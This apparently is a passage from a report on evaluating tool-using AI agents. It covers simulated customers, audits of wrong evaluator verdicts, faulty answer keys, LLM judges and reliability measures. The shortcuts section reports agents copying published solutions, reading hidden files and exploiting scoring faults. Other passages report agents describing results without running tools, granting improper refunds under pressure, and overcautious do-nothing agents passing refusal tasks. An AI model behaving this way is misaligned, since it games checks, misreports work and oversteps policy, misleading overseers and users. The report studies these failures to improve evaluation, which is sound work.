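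Each simulated user did each task only once, so chance accounts for part of the spread. But on 114 retail tasks, chance alone would produce an average spread of about 11 points among seven equally good simulated users, and the actual spread was 30. The retailer's two models were six points apart. If their developers used different simulated users, that gap is very weak evidence that one model is better.

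The same model scored 79.5% in Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an independent run on a corrected set of the airline tasks. That score is in the middle of the table's range.

### People in the customer's place

Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated user with people. Participants read a τ-bench customer's instructions and chatted with the agent, and the benchmark's usual evaluator graded the agent pass or fail.

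The first, *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, January 2026), recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, most of them through Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The agent was GPT-4o. To choose the tasks, the researchers ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and grouped the tasks by how many runs succeeded. They then took three tasks from each of the six possible success rates, from 0% to 100%. Each participant did four of these 18 tasks.

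The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with US participants, about five points below its simulated score of 50% on the same 18 tasks. The simulated score is 50% by construction because the tasks include equal numbers from each level. GPT-4o's 67.8% with a simulated user on all 115 retail tasks is not a fair comparison, because the 18 tasks are a harder mix. Larger gaps at particular levels partly cancel out in the overall figure. The agent succeeded with people 30.8% of the time on tasks that it had failed in all five simulated runs, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five. The average gap across levels, ignoring its direction, was 15.1 points.

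In a separate test on all the retail tasks, Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. They could not tell whether Sonnet 4.5 was better at playing the customer or had seen the tasks in training.

Results also depended on who the participants were. Among US participants, the agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people over 55, where the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% with African American Vernacular English speakers, though the latter group had only 22 people. Differences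 between countries were smaller and not statistically significant. A retailer that tests with one simulated customer would not detect such variation, and its agent's success rate in deployment would depend partly on who shops there.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and judged who was at fault. With simulated users, the agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of cases and the user alone in 40.0%. With people, the figures were 24.5% and 62.2%. A developer who studied only simulated failures would probably focus on the agent's mistakes and might never learn how it handles a customer who misunderstands a question.

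### Five runs as a measure of difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulated users make the hardest tasks look harder than they are and moderately difficult ones look easier. Part of this pattern may come from how they measured difficulty, because they used the same five runs both to put a task in the 0% group and to calculate its simulated score.

Five runs are a noisy measure. An agent that succeeds at a task 20% of the time in the long run will still fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The agent therefore probably scored 0% on some tasks by chance, and would have done better on a second try with either people or the same simulated user. This regression to the mean is easy to mistake for a real difference between people and the simulated user, because a score of 0% can't go down.

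A rough calculation suggests how much it explains. If every long-run success rate is equally likely beforehand, then after *s* successes in *n* runs the expected rate is

$$\frac{s+1}{n+2}$$

| Successes in five simulated runs | Simulated score | Expected if rerun | With US participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

On this assumption, regression to the mean accounts for nearly half of the gap on the hardest tasks, but only three of the 21 points on the moderate ones. The assumption is a little pessimistic, since the agent passed about two-thirds of all retail tasks and high pass rates were more common than low ones. Correcting for this raises both expected scores, so regression to the mean explains more of the gap on the hardest tasks and less of the gap on the moderate ones. The correction also probably lifts the simulated average above 50%, which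 would widen the overall gap with people beyond five points.

The finding that the agent does better with simulated users than with real ones is better supported for moderately difficult tasks than for hard ones. Both results are based on three tasks per difficulty level, and a few new simulated runs of the same 18 tasks would show how much of each gap is real. Regression to the mean can't explain the difference between dialects, because both groups worked from the same pool of tasks.

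### The larger study

In the second study, *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, March 2026), 451 people living in the United States played the customers. They covered all 165 retail and airline tasks three times, for a total of 495 conversations. The agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with these participants. It did better with most of the general-purpose models tested as simulated users, succeeding up to 77.8% of the time.

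Their transcripts suggest this is because people write shorter, less polite messages than GPT-4o does. In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier, and the agent asks for a name and ZIP code. A participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273", ran into an error and needed eight turns to finish. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three. Across all tasks, 29.0% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1.0% of GPT-4o's. People were polite in 15.3% of their messages and GPT-4o in 49.0%.

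A lower success rate doesn't prove that a simulated user is realistic. The agent scored lower with four models trained specially to imitate people than it did with real participants. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following complicated instructions.

This study is less exposed to regression to the mean because it measured a task's difficulty by the agent's average success across all 31 simulated users. Unlike the first study, Zhou and colleagues' study also compared groups of participants with each other, and their success rates differed by an average of 8.1 points across difficulty levels. GPT-4o differed from people by only slightly more, 9.6 points, while GPT-5.1 differed by 17.2. Some of the 15.1-point difference in Seshadri and colleagues' study would probably have appeared between two groups of people.

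In a survey after each conversation, participants often disagreed with the evaluator. They judged 70.6% of the officially failed conversations successful, and about a third of the official passes unsuccessful or only partly successful. By these figures, participants counted roughly 68% of conversations as successes, close to the official 63.6%, but disagreed with the evaluator on nearly half of all conversations.

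The participants may have been wrong. A customer may not notice that a refund went to the wrong card, and may be happy with a refund that the policy forbids. But the evaluator fails any conversation that leaves the database in a different state from the expected one, even if the customer changed the request and got what they asked for. A retailer would want to know about both kinds of failure, and neither measure can replace the other.

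### What the two studies agree on

The 45.2% and the 63.6% measure different things, since the studies used different agents and different mixes of tasks. Their findings are still reasonably consistent. In both studies, simulated users were about two to three times as likely as people to be polite in a given message, and the agent did somewhat better with simulated users on average. The second study gives the better estimate of this performance gap because it covered every task and compared many simulated users with people on the same tasks.

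Both studies measure success rates, but neither can show whether tests with simulated users rank competing agents correctly, because people talked to only one agent in each study. If simulated users raised every agent's success rate equally, the ranking would not change. But suppose model B is worse than model A partly because it often fails to ask for an order number. A simulated customer who gives the number unprompted would hide that weakness and make the gap between the two models look smaller than it is. Zhou and colleagues also tested Gemini 3.1 Pro as a second agent, but only with simulated users.

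The participants in both studies were also playing a part. They had no water bottle to return and no money at stake, and they took the customer's name and wishes from a sheet of instructions. This could bias the results in either direction. A participant can fail a task by misreading the sheet, while a real customer already knows what they want. But a paid participant has less reason than a real customer to lie, lose patience or close the window.

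Zhou and colleagues also used a language model to screen the conversations, and kept only those in which the participant had played the role properly. This makes the comparison with simulated users cleaner, but it probably removed some of the confusion that a deployed agent has to handle.

### Why developers use simulated customers

The obvious reason to simulate customers is cost. In Jain and Sandhu's tests, the model playing the customer cost between 0.6 and 18 cents per conversation. With Gemma-31B, at under two cents, a full set of 375 conversations costs less than seven dollars, excluding the cost of running the agent. Seshadri and colleagues expected their participants to need 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that rate, 375 conversations would take people nearly 60 hours.

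The retailer can also reuse simulated customers. If it rewrites its agent's instructions, it can test the new version the same day on the same customers with the same problems. Running each task many times shows how consistent an agent is, which pass^k measures. The retailer can also test how the agent handles difficult requests before real customers make them, such as when a customer insists on a refund ten times over the limit.

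Zhou and colleagues did more than most to expose the faults of simulated users, but they still recommend them for broad comparisons. They suggest that developers then run a smaller set of tasks, both easy and hard, with people and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same. The retailer might compare five models with simulated customers, then ask employees to try the best two.

Prompting simulated customers to behave more like people can make them less realistic in other ways. Zhou and colleagues wrote a prompt that told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express doubt and show frustration. On 50 tasks, the share of its messages that were polite fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share that expressed uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The gap between success rates with the simulated customer and with people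 also grew, from 18 points to 29.

### Checking the simulated customer

Researchers have tried several ways of measuring how good a simulated user is. Zhou and colleagues compare it with people using their User-Sim Index, the unweighted average of six scores out of 100. Four scores cover behaviour, such as how much the user reveals and how it reacts to errors. The other two measure how closely the agent's success rates and the user's survey answers match those obtained with real people. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. Stronger models were not reliably better at playing customers.

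An average like this can hide what matters for a particular purpose. Of the models in their main comparison, GPT-4o came closest to people on success rates, but its writing style was among the least human. A retailer forecasting success rates might still reasonably choose it.

Jain and Sandhu examine a narrower question: whether the simulated user followed its instructions. They had Claude Opus 4.8 write four to eight criteria for each task, such as not giving a phone number before the agent asks for it, and then grade the conversations. A simulated user failed if it broke any criterion. In 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded, the simulated user had broken its instructions, most often by giving information too early.

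Early disclosure by simulated customers hardly changed the agent's success rate, so nobody would notice it from the scores. But it did change the test, as agents whose customers said too much made about one fewer tool call on average in successful conversations. In telecom, the agent had a success rate of 94.7% whether Claude Sonnet 4.6 or GPT-4.1-mini played the customer, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed all its instructions in only 47.4% of conversations, compared with 73.7% for GPT-4.1-mini.

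Jain and Sandhu stress that following instructions is different from being realistic, since a real customer may well open with a name and phone number. In addition, the model that wrote their criteria also did the grading, and one person checked only a small sample. In telecom, where a program could verify the simulated customer's actions, 54 conversations lacked an action the customer should have taken, and the model had marked every criterion as met in 23 of them.

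In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) tested in November whether such checks would catch a bad simulated user. They took real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and designs, and had a simulated user replay each session twice, once normally and once with a deliberate defect. In the defective replays, it pursued the wrong goal, approved broken work or favoured one agent. A good check should score the defective replay lower than the normal one.

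Of four checks adapted from earlier studies, two caught six of the ten faults, one caught five and one caught none. The check that caught none came from the March study of 451 people, though that study had tried it only on customer-service tasks, not on building software. None of the four detected a simulated user that favoured one agent, even though this fault changed the agents' scores and their ranking. It is probably the most damaging of the ten for a buyer comparing two models.

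Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built a set of checks that caught all ten faults. They had designed the faults themselves, so other researchers will need to try the checks on different ones. One check directly tests whether simulated users rank agents in the same order as a reference ranking. The team also compared six simulated users on 351 real sessions and found that the one that behaved most like the original users did not rank agents best.

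## How often automatic scoring gets the verdict wrong

An agent can serve a simulated customer correctly and still fail the task if the evaluator scores it incorrectly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, measured how often evaluators are wrong on four of the benchmarks described so far. They ran an agent on each benchmark, had experts review the trajectories from 496 tasks, and compared the experts' verdicts with the official ones.

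### The audit of 496 tasks

Three experts looked at the user's request, the agent's tool calls and their results, the changes to the environment and the final reply. They then decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted. Their verdict differed from the official one on 92 tasks, or 18.5%.

| Benchmark | Evaluator | Tasks | Disagreements | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench retail | program that checks the database and replies | 112 | 11 | 9.8% |
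| MCP-Atlas | LLM judge that scores the final answer | 89 | 12 | 13.5% |
| BFCL v4 | program that checks calls or simulator state | 200 | 40 | 20.0% |
| LiveMCPBench | LLM judge that reads the trajectory | 95 | 29 | 30.5% |
| Total | | 496 | 92 | 18.5% |

The participants who played τ-bench customers disagreed with the evaluator on nearly half of their conversations, far more often than the experts did, but unlike the experts, they couldn't see the database.

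In the 11 disagreements on τ²-bench, automatic scoring marked eight successes as failures and three failures as successes. These errors partly cancel out, so correcting all 11 verdicts would raise the agent's score by only five tasks, or about 4.5 points.

Vaghasiya and colleagues examined 50 multi-turn tasks from BFCL. The evaluator failed the agent on 25 of them, 20 of them because the simulator's state differed from the expected one. Some of these 20 failures were genuine, because the agent had left out a required action. In others, the state differed only in ways irrelevant to the request, such as punctuation, or the evaluator had stopped the run before the agent could correct a mistake.

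LiveMCPBench had the highest error rate, and its scores were also unstable. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran the same agent through all 95 tasks 23 times and got scores from 57.9% to 76.8%, with an average of 69.4%. The scores varied partly because the default software has a language model write a new list of key points for every task in every run. A second model call then grades the agent against that list, so an agent that did the same thing twice could face different criteria. The agent's behaviour also varied between runs, and the experiment can't separate the two causes without grading the same trajectories repeatedly.

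The standard deviation across the 23 runs was 5.4 points. If the retailer tested two equally good agents once each on a benchmark that varied this much, their scores would differ by six points or more about 40% of the time.

### Two disputed verdicts

In one task, a customer wanted to cancel two flight reservations and asked what any other upcoming flights would cost in total. Two other reservations remained, one for $402 and one for $306, so the agent answered $708. It made all five expected tool calls and left the database in the right state. But the evaluator failed the agent because its reply didn't contain "1628", a total that included flights the customer was cancelling. An agent that gave only the correct total would fail this task every time.

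In another case, a customer asked to return two orders, and the agent transferred the customer to a human employee without processing either return. The agent passed because the expected database contained no returns and the criteria did not require a call to the return function. Vaghasiya and colleagues count this as a wrong pass, but they do not explain why the answer key expected no returns, and if the shop's policy ruled them out, refusing them would have been right.

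### How far to trust the audit

The audit used only one agent per benchmark, Kimi K2.6 on τ²-bench and MiniMax-M2.7 on the other three. An evaluator can wrongly fail an agent only if it did the task and wrongly pass it only if it didn't, so the error rate depends partly on how good the agent is. Other agents might have put the benchmarks in a different order in the table. With no second agent to compare on any benchmark, the audit also can't show whether the errors changed how agents rank.

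The experts spent 89 hours on the review, or about 10.8 minutes per task. If all three read every trajectory, each averaged less than four minutes per trajectory, which is little time for a long conversation with many tool calls.

Vaghasiya and colleagues also propose a rival benchmark, Tool-Veritas, so they have an interest in finding fault with the existing ones. They report that its verdicts matched the experts' 95.5% of the time, but they measured this on different tasks and mostly different models, and they say it is not a controlled comparison.

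The audit also mistakenly lists the flight example under τ²-bench retail, an online shop that sells no flights. Either the sample included some airline tasks or the example was mislabelled, so the 9.8% may not describe retail alone. The general finding is still believable because several other teams have independently found the same kinds of error.

### What wrong verdicts do to a ranking

Suppose an agent really completes a share *p* of the tasks. The evaluator wrongly fails a share *f* of its successes and wrongly passes a share *g* of its failures. The agent's score is then

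$$\text{score} = p(1-f) + (1-p)g$$

If *f* and *g* are the same for two agents, the gap between their expected scores is

$$(p_A - p_B)(1 - f - g)$$

The gap shrinks, but the better agent stays ahead as long as *f* and *g* add up to less than 1. Errors that favour one agent can reverse the order. In this invented example, the evaluator passes 10% of each agent's failures throughout.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
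|---|---|---|
| Tasks really completed | 80% | 74% |
| Score if the evaluator fails 10% of each agent's successes | 74.0% | 69.2% |
| Score if it fails 15% of A's successes and 5% of B's | 70.0% | 72.9% |

About 10% of all verdicts are wrong in both cases. When the errors fall equally on both agents, the retailer needs about 80% more tasks to tell them apart with the same confidence, but it will eventually pick the right one. In the last row, more tasks would only make the retailer more confident in the wrong choice. This could happen if A tidied the punctuation in every address it recorded and the evaluator counted each change as a mistake.

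Random errors still matter if the retailer wants to know an agent's success rate. Agent A's score in the second row is six points too low, which could put it below a minimum standard that it actually meets.

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) describes an extreme case of scoring errors that favour one style of agent. The agents used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The original evaluator checked each agent's answer for a few words from a reference text, but the reference texts described the task instead of giving the answer. One read "Weather analysis for Mumbai", so an agent could pass with an invented forecast that mentioned the weather.

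Gurram wrote a stricter program that checks the tool calls, their arguments, any changes to stored data, and whether the values in the answer came from the correct tool results. On the same 306 trajectories, Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% with the word search and 5.6% with the new program, largely because it rarely ran any tools. The scaffold let a model write a tool call and a final answer in the same message, then accepted the answer without running the call. Across seven models, the two scoring methods ranked 12 of the 21 pairs in the same order and nine in the opposite order (Kendall's τ = 0.14). The word search was much cruder than the evaluators in the audit, so those evaluators probably affect rankings less.

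### Faulty answer keys and repairs

Many wrong verdicts come from mistakes in the answer key. In *SABER*, a study done at Amazon, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025) checked τ-bench's retail and airline tasks and found keys that broke the benchmark's own policies. The shop lets customers exchange an item only for a different version, but one key required the agent to exchange an item for the same version. The airline offers a certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation, but another key included a $150 certificate for a customer who wanted neither a change nor a cancellation. An agent that followed the policy would fail both tasks.

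Automatically generated tasks can have worse answer keys. Gurram found that 360 of 945 stored keys contradicted the request. In many cases, the program that wrote the tasks had randomly picked details such as a product number separately for the request and the key.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, reviewed all 50 of τ-bench's airline tasks and judged 25 of them faulty. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had database or grading errors. They learned only afterwards that Cuadron and colleagues had done similar work. The two teams agreed on 41 of the 50 tasks, including 20 that both judged faulty, but disagreed about whether the other nine were fair.

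Princeton's agent leaderboard, HAL, now uses a cleaned set that keeps 26 of the 50 tasks. Scores for the 13 agents on HAL's *Benchmark* page for the cleaned set range from 32.1% to 83.1%. On its *Benchmark* page for the original 50 tasks, scores range from 21.3% to 58.8%. The gap between the best and worst agents grew from 37.5 to 51 points, which fits the formula above, since removing wrong verdicts should widen the gaps between agents.

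Kirgis and colleagues report an even larger relative change in pass^5, the probability that an agent succeeds in all five attempts at a task. The average across 13 agents rose from 20.8% to 40.0% after they excluded the faulty tasks. Some of this increase may come from how they chose the tasks. They first looked for tasks that almost every agent failed, and removing such tasks raises scores even if some of them were fair. They also told the language models that helped with the review to examine only failed runs, so the models could not find undeserved passes. The cleaned sets are also small, and in a set of 26 tasks, each task is worth almost four percentage points.

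Sierra repaired the tasks instead of removing them. The τ³-bench release in March 2026 corrected wrong expected actions, clarified ambiguous tasks and tightened some criteria. Sierra credits many of the changes to Amazon's audit and others to contributors including Anthropic. According to EvalScope's documentation, there were more than 75 fixes. Scores from before and after the repairs are therefore not directly comparable, even on a domain with the same name. If the retailer's 84% and 78% came from different versions, the gap might be due more to the repairs than to the models.

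It is hard to say how many faults remain. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, a separate paper with the same title as the audit, Koren, Bar-Haim and Goldsteen (2026) had two language models rate how well the expected behaviour in the repaired airline tasks matched the customer's request. Their average scores were 3.5 and 4.5 on a scale from 1 to 10. These ratings are weak evidence that the answer keys are still wrong, because τ³-bench usually records only the final outcome, such as whether to approve a cancellation, and the models may have given lower scores because the steps were missing.

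Fixing a benchmark's faulty tasks can raise some agents' scores more than others. Terminal-Bench (2026), a benchmark for agents that use a computer's command line, fixed 28 of its 89 tasks in May. Most of the agents its developers retested scored higher, and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained the most, at 12.1%. The unequal gains suggest that the faulty tasks had held some agents back more than others, although chance differences between runs would also produce unequal gains.

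### How reliable LLM judges are

*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six LLM judges on 3,808 artificial business tasks. The judges scored an agent's tool calls on the choice of tools, the arguments, the order and how much of the request the calls covered. A program scored the same calls against a known solution, and the researchers measured how closely each judge's scores matched the program's, with 100% meaning the scores were identical.

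When the requests were vague and the judges had no answer key, all six judges agreed with the program 77% to 82% of the time, regardless of their size. Showing them the key did not always help, and it lowered GPT-5.4's average by 1.5 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 3.9. Asking judges to reason step by step added at most 0.3 points. Detailed scoring criteria added up to 6.5 points for one combination of judge and agent, but lowered agreement on hard requests for another.

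Flaws in the program may explain some of the mismatch. It compares the order of calls position by position, so one harmless extra lookup at the start shifts every later call out of place. A judge that sensibly ignored the lookup would then agree less with the program. Vague requests may also have several reasonable solutions, while the program checks for only one. Still, when Verma and colleagues compared the program with people, they agreed on 92.7% of scores.

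Human annotators also make mistakes. Gurram had three annotators label 100 trajectories and compared their majority verdicts with those from 17 combinations of LLM judge and prompt. Agreement, measured by Cohen's κ (kappa), ranged from 0.21 to 0.72, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The stricter program's verdicts differed from the annotators' on 18 of the 85 trajectories it could check. When Gurram compared these 18 cases with the correct tool results, the program was right in 16, the annotators in none, and two were unclear. The annotators had judged the agents against the same vague reference texts as the LLM judges. In eight of the 18 cases, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

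Unreliable judges can also hide the effect of a fault that a developer is trying to measure. Gurram changed one detail in an agent's first tool call, for example by replacing London with Manchester, and compared the results with normal runs of the same tasks. The share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5% when the stricter program scored them. When a panel of three LLM judges scored them, the rise was only 2.5 points, which could be due to chance. A developer who relied on the panel might conclude that the agent handles such mistakes well.

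### Points without the intended work

An evaluator can follow its rules exactly and still give a misleading score if an agent can satisfy those rules without the ability the designers wanted to test. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, looked for such cases in 2,385 trajectories from 15 benchmarks, mostly in coding and research.

Agents can take different shortcuts depending on what the benchmark makes available to them. An agent might find a published solution, read a file that the designers meant to keep hidden, work out the pattern behind automatically generated tasks, or use feedback on earlier attempts to infer the answer. The scoring software may also have a fault that the agent can exploit. In one AutoLab task, an agent that had to design an efficient sorting network wrote out a published design known to be optimal.

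A language model reviewed the evidence from each run to assess whether a shortcut was available, whether the agent used it, and whether the result earned credit. A run would count if an empty submission received full marks, even though the agent had done nothing to exploit the fault, but not if the agent read a hidden file without using it.

The rate varied widely between benchmarks. Shao and colleagues found such cases in 331 of 494 trajectories (67.0%) from Frontier Science, a benchmark of scientific problems, and in 24 of 36 (66.7%) from AutoLab. The rate was at most 21.7% on every other benchmark, and zero on some. Without Frontier Science, the overall rate would be about 5%. Even 5% is probably too high for ordinary runs, because five of the sets contained only trajectories that already looked suspicious.

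On 53 Frontier Science trajectories that people had labelled, the reviewing model missed nine of the 38 in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer.

Shortcuts can raise scores substantially. In a set of Frontier Science trajectories, those that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 out of 1, compared with 0.403 for the rest. In the four other cases that allowed a comparison, the shortcut raised the score by between 0.62 and 1.00. These are individual cases, so they don't show how much benchmark scores are inflated on average.

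This can happen without an agent breaking a rule or intending to cheat. Many of the agents searched for information, which the tasks allowed. A company that wants an assistant to find known results might be delighted with an agent that goes straight to the right paper, but the score would mislead a laboratory that wants an agent to solve unsolved problems.

### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

None of the 15 benchmarks tests customer service. τ-bench does, and it has a simpler shortcut. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that 38% of the original airline tasks involved a request that the agent should refuse, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The correct outcome for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent that gives only empty replies passes all of them and scores 38%, compared with GPT-4o's 35%.

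In the retail domain, the do-nothing agent passes only 6% of tasks. This scoring still favours agents that refuse too readily or give up early. If most of the retailer's customers ask for refunds they are entitled to, an overcautious agent would look better on the airline tasks than in use.

Zhu and colleagues wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist to help designers find such problems. Its two main conditions are task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task is supposed to test. Outcome validity means that a pass from the evaluator indicates success. The do-nothing agent's pass violates task validity because the agent has no ability to handle tickets. The $708 verdict violates outcome validity because the evaluator rejected the agent's work even though it had done the task.

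To keep tasks valid, designers should use the same tool versions in every run, clear data left over from earlier runs and keep the answers where agents can't reach them. They should check every answer key, preferably by writing a program that can solve the task. They should also investigate odd results, such as an agent failing easy tasks but passing hard ones.

The checks for outcome validity depend on the type of evaluator. A program that compares databases should accept every correct final state and detect changes to unrelated records. A program that searches for text should not pass an agent for listing every possible answer. Designers who use an LLM judge should test its accuracy and consistency first. A third part of the checklist covers reporting. Designers should publish known faults, statistical uncertainty and scores for simple baselines.

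When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, seven had problems with task validity, seven with outcome validity and all ten with reporting. Some of the faults inflated agents' scores, while others lowered them. KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, overstated the share of correct programs by about 31 points because it ran them on too few kinds of input. In OSWorld, which tests whether agents can use a computer, changes to real websites had broken 13 of the 46 web-browser tasks, which lowered one agent's score on those tasks by 28 points.

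### What reading trajectories adds

Kirgis and colleagues argue that evaluators should read trajectories as well as count passes. In 13 of the 25 airline tasks they considered sound, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. They used an LLM judge to find the runs in which the agent gave in and granted an improper refund, credit or upgrade. The benchmark counts an improper refund and an unnecessary refusal as one failure each, so its scores don't show how often an agent gives in. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had similar pass^5 scores, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in about four times as often.

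Trajectories can also explain a low score. Kirgis and colleagues describe how researchers at Transluce, an AI research organization, raised an agent's performance on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing software packages missing from the scaffold. The pass rate alone did not show that the agent lacked tools it needed.

People don't have time to read thousands of trajectories, so language models would do most of the reading, which raises the objection that they have the same faults as other LLM judges. Kirgis and colleagues reply that spotting one specified behaviour is easier than completing a long task. Their results support using models as a first filter. When asked to find faulty airline tasks, GPT-5 found 23 of the 25 that the researchers had identified, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 24. But GPT-5 also flagged 12 other tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged nine, so a person still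 had to check the flagged tasks.

The retailer could reduce the work by starting with the tasks where its two agents got different verdicts. Suppose it runs both on 100 tasks, and only A passes 14 of them and only B passes eight. Those 22 tasks account for the six-point gap in their scores. Reading both agents' trajectories on them would take about eight hours at the audit's pace, compared with 36 hours for all 200 trajectories. The retailer should also read a few of the tasks that both agents passed, in case the evaluator missed the same mistake in both.

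## Repeated runs, failing tools and unwanted actions

One successful run doesn't show that an agent can complete a task reliably. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can process one refund correctly and get an identical one wrong. An average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails the same few tasks from one that sometimes fails any of them.

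### Success in every attempt

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k") with τ-bench to measure the difference. It is the probability that an agent succeeds in all of *k* separate attempts at the same task, averaged across tasks. If the agent attempts a task *n* times and succeeds *c* times, the estimate for that task is

$$\text{pass}^k = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The lower number counts the ways to pick *k* runs from the *n*, and the upper number counts the ways to pick *k* successful runs. Five runs contain ten pairs. If four runs succeeded, six of the pairs consist of two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.6. Squaring the observed success rate of 0.8 would give 0.64, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average.

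An older measure, pass@k, is the probability of at least one success in *k* attempts. Suppose a steady agent always passes eight of ten tasks and always fails the other two, while an erratic agent has an 80% chance of passing each task.

| Attempts (*k*) | Steady agent, pass^k | Erratic agent, pass^k | Steady agent, pass@k | Erratic agent, pass@k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
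| 2 | 80% | 64% | 80% | 96% |
| 4 | 80% | 41% | 80% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 80% | 17% | 80% | over 99.9% |

The erratic agent looks much better on pass@k, a metric that suits work where somebody can check several attempts and keep a good one but is a poor measure for refunds, because each attempt may move money.

If each customer asks once and the requests resemble the tasks, both agents fail 20% of customers, so the erratic agent's pass^8 of 17% does not mean that it would fail 83% of them. But the retailer can find out which two kinds of request the steady agent fails and send those to employees, which it can't do with the erratic agent.

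Agents with similar average success rates can differ in how consistent their results are across repeated runs. Princeton's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for the 26 cleaned airline tasks, includes two agents with success rates of 65.4% and 67.7%. The first agent got the same result in all five runs on eight of the tasks, while the second did so on 14.

GPT-4o passed about 61% of the original τ-bench retail tasks, but its pass^8, the chance of passing the same task in all eight runs, was only about 25%. If it had a 61% chance of passing every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%, so it must have been fairly dependable on some tasks. Some of the inconsistency may have come from the simulated customer, whose messages also varied between runs.

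### Errors over a long task

A task can require many steps, and an error in any of them may ruin the result. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and its errors are independent, it gets all *m* steps right with probability *rᵐ*. An agent that is 99% reliable on each step would complete 50 steps without error about 60% of the time, and 100 steps about 37%. To complete 50 steps without error 95% of the time, it would need to be about 99.9% reliable on each.

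Real agents can do better than this because they notice and repair some of their errors. An agent that opens the wrong order may see that the customer's name doesn't match and look again. If it repairs four errors in five, lasting errors fall from 1% to 0.2% of steps, and the 50-step task succeeds about 90% of the time.

An error that the agent misses can cause others. If it has the wrong order open, it checks the wrong return date, quotes the wrong price and refunds the wrong amount. How this affects the calculation depends on how the 99% was measured. If it is an average over all the steps of complete tasks, the formula underestimates the share of runs without errors, because linked errors are concentrated in fewer runs. In 100 runs of 50 steps, 50 of the 5,000 steps would be wrong. If each first mistake led to four more in the same run, those errors would affect at most ten runs, and at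 least 90 would have none.

If the 99% came from tests of single steps, however, the formula may be too optimistic, because agents can become less reliable as a task goes on. Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026), in *Beyond the Leaderboard*, reviewed 27 papers and concluded that failure compounds non-linearly with task length. Independent errors would also produce that pattern, since *rᵐ* is non-linear. The review's stronger evidence against independence is that agents in long tasks repeat calls that have already failed and lose track of the goal. In one 2025 test of web agents, success rates fell from 40% to 50% on short tasks to below 10% when the same tasks came with a longer history, though the drop may be smaller for newer models.

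### Whether reliability rises with accuracy

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) defines twelve measures of reliability in four groups, using ideas from fields such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Group | What the measures cover |
|---|---|
| Consistency | whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions in a similar order, and similar costs |
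| Robustness | how much accuracy remains when tools fail, data formats change or somebody rewords the request |
| Predictability | whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and separates successes from failures |
| Safety | how often the agent breaks rules, and how serious the violations are |

Researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. Each model did the 26 cleaned airline tasks and 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing and files. The researchers ran every task five times under identical conditions, then repeated the tasks with injected faults, altered formats and reworded requests.

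Outcome consistency for a task is (2*p̂* − 1)², where *p̂* is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that passes all five runs scores 1, one that passes four scores 0.36, and one that passes three scores 0.04. An agent that fails all five also scores 1, because consistent failure counts the same as consistent success. On Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's results page, the least accurate agent solved 16.7% of tasks but had the fifth-highest outcome consistency.

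Rabanser and colleagues conclude that reliability improved only slightly over two years of rising accuracy. The averages below, calculated from the tracker's figures, show which parts of reliability improved. Overall reliability is the mean of consistency, predictability and robustness.

| | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
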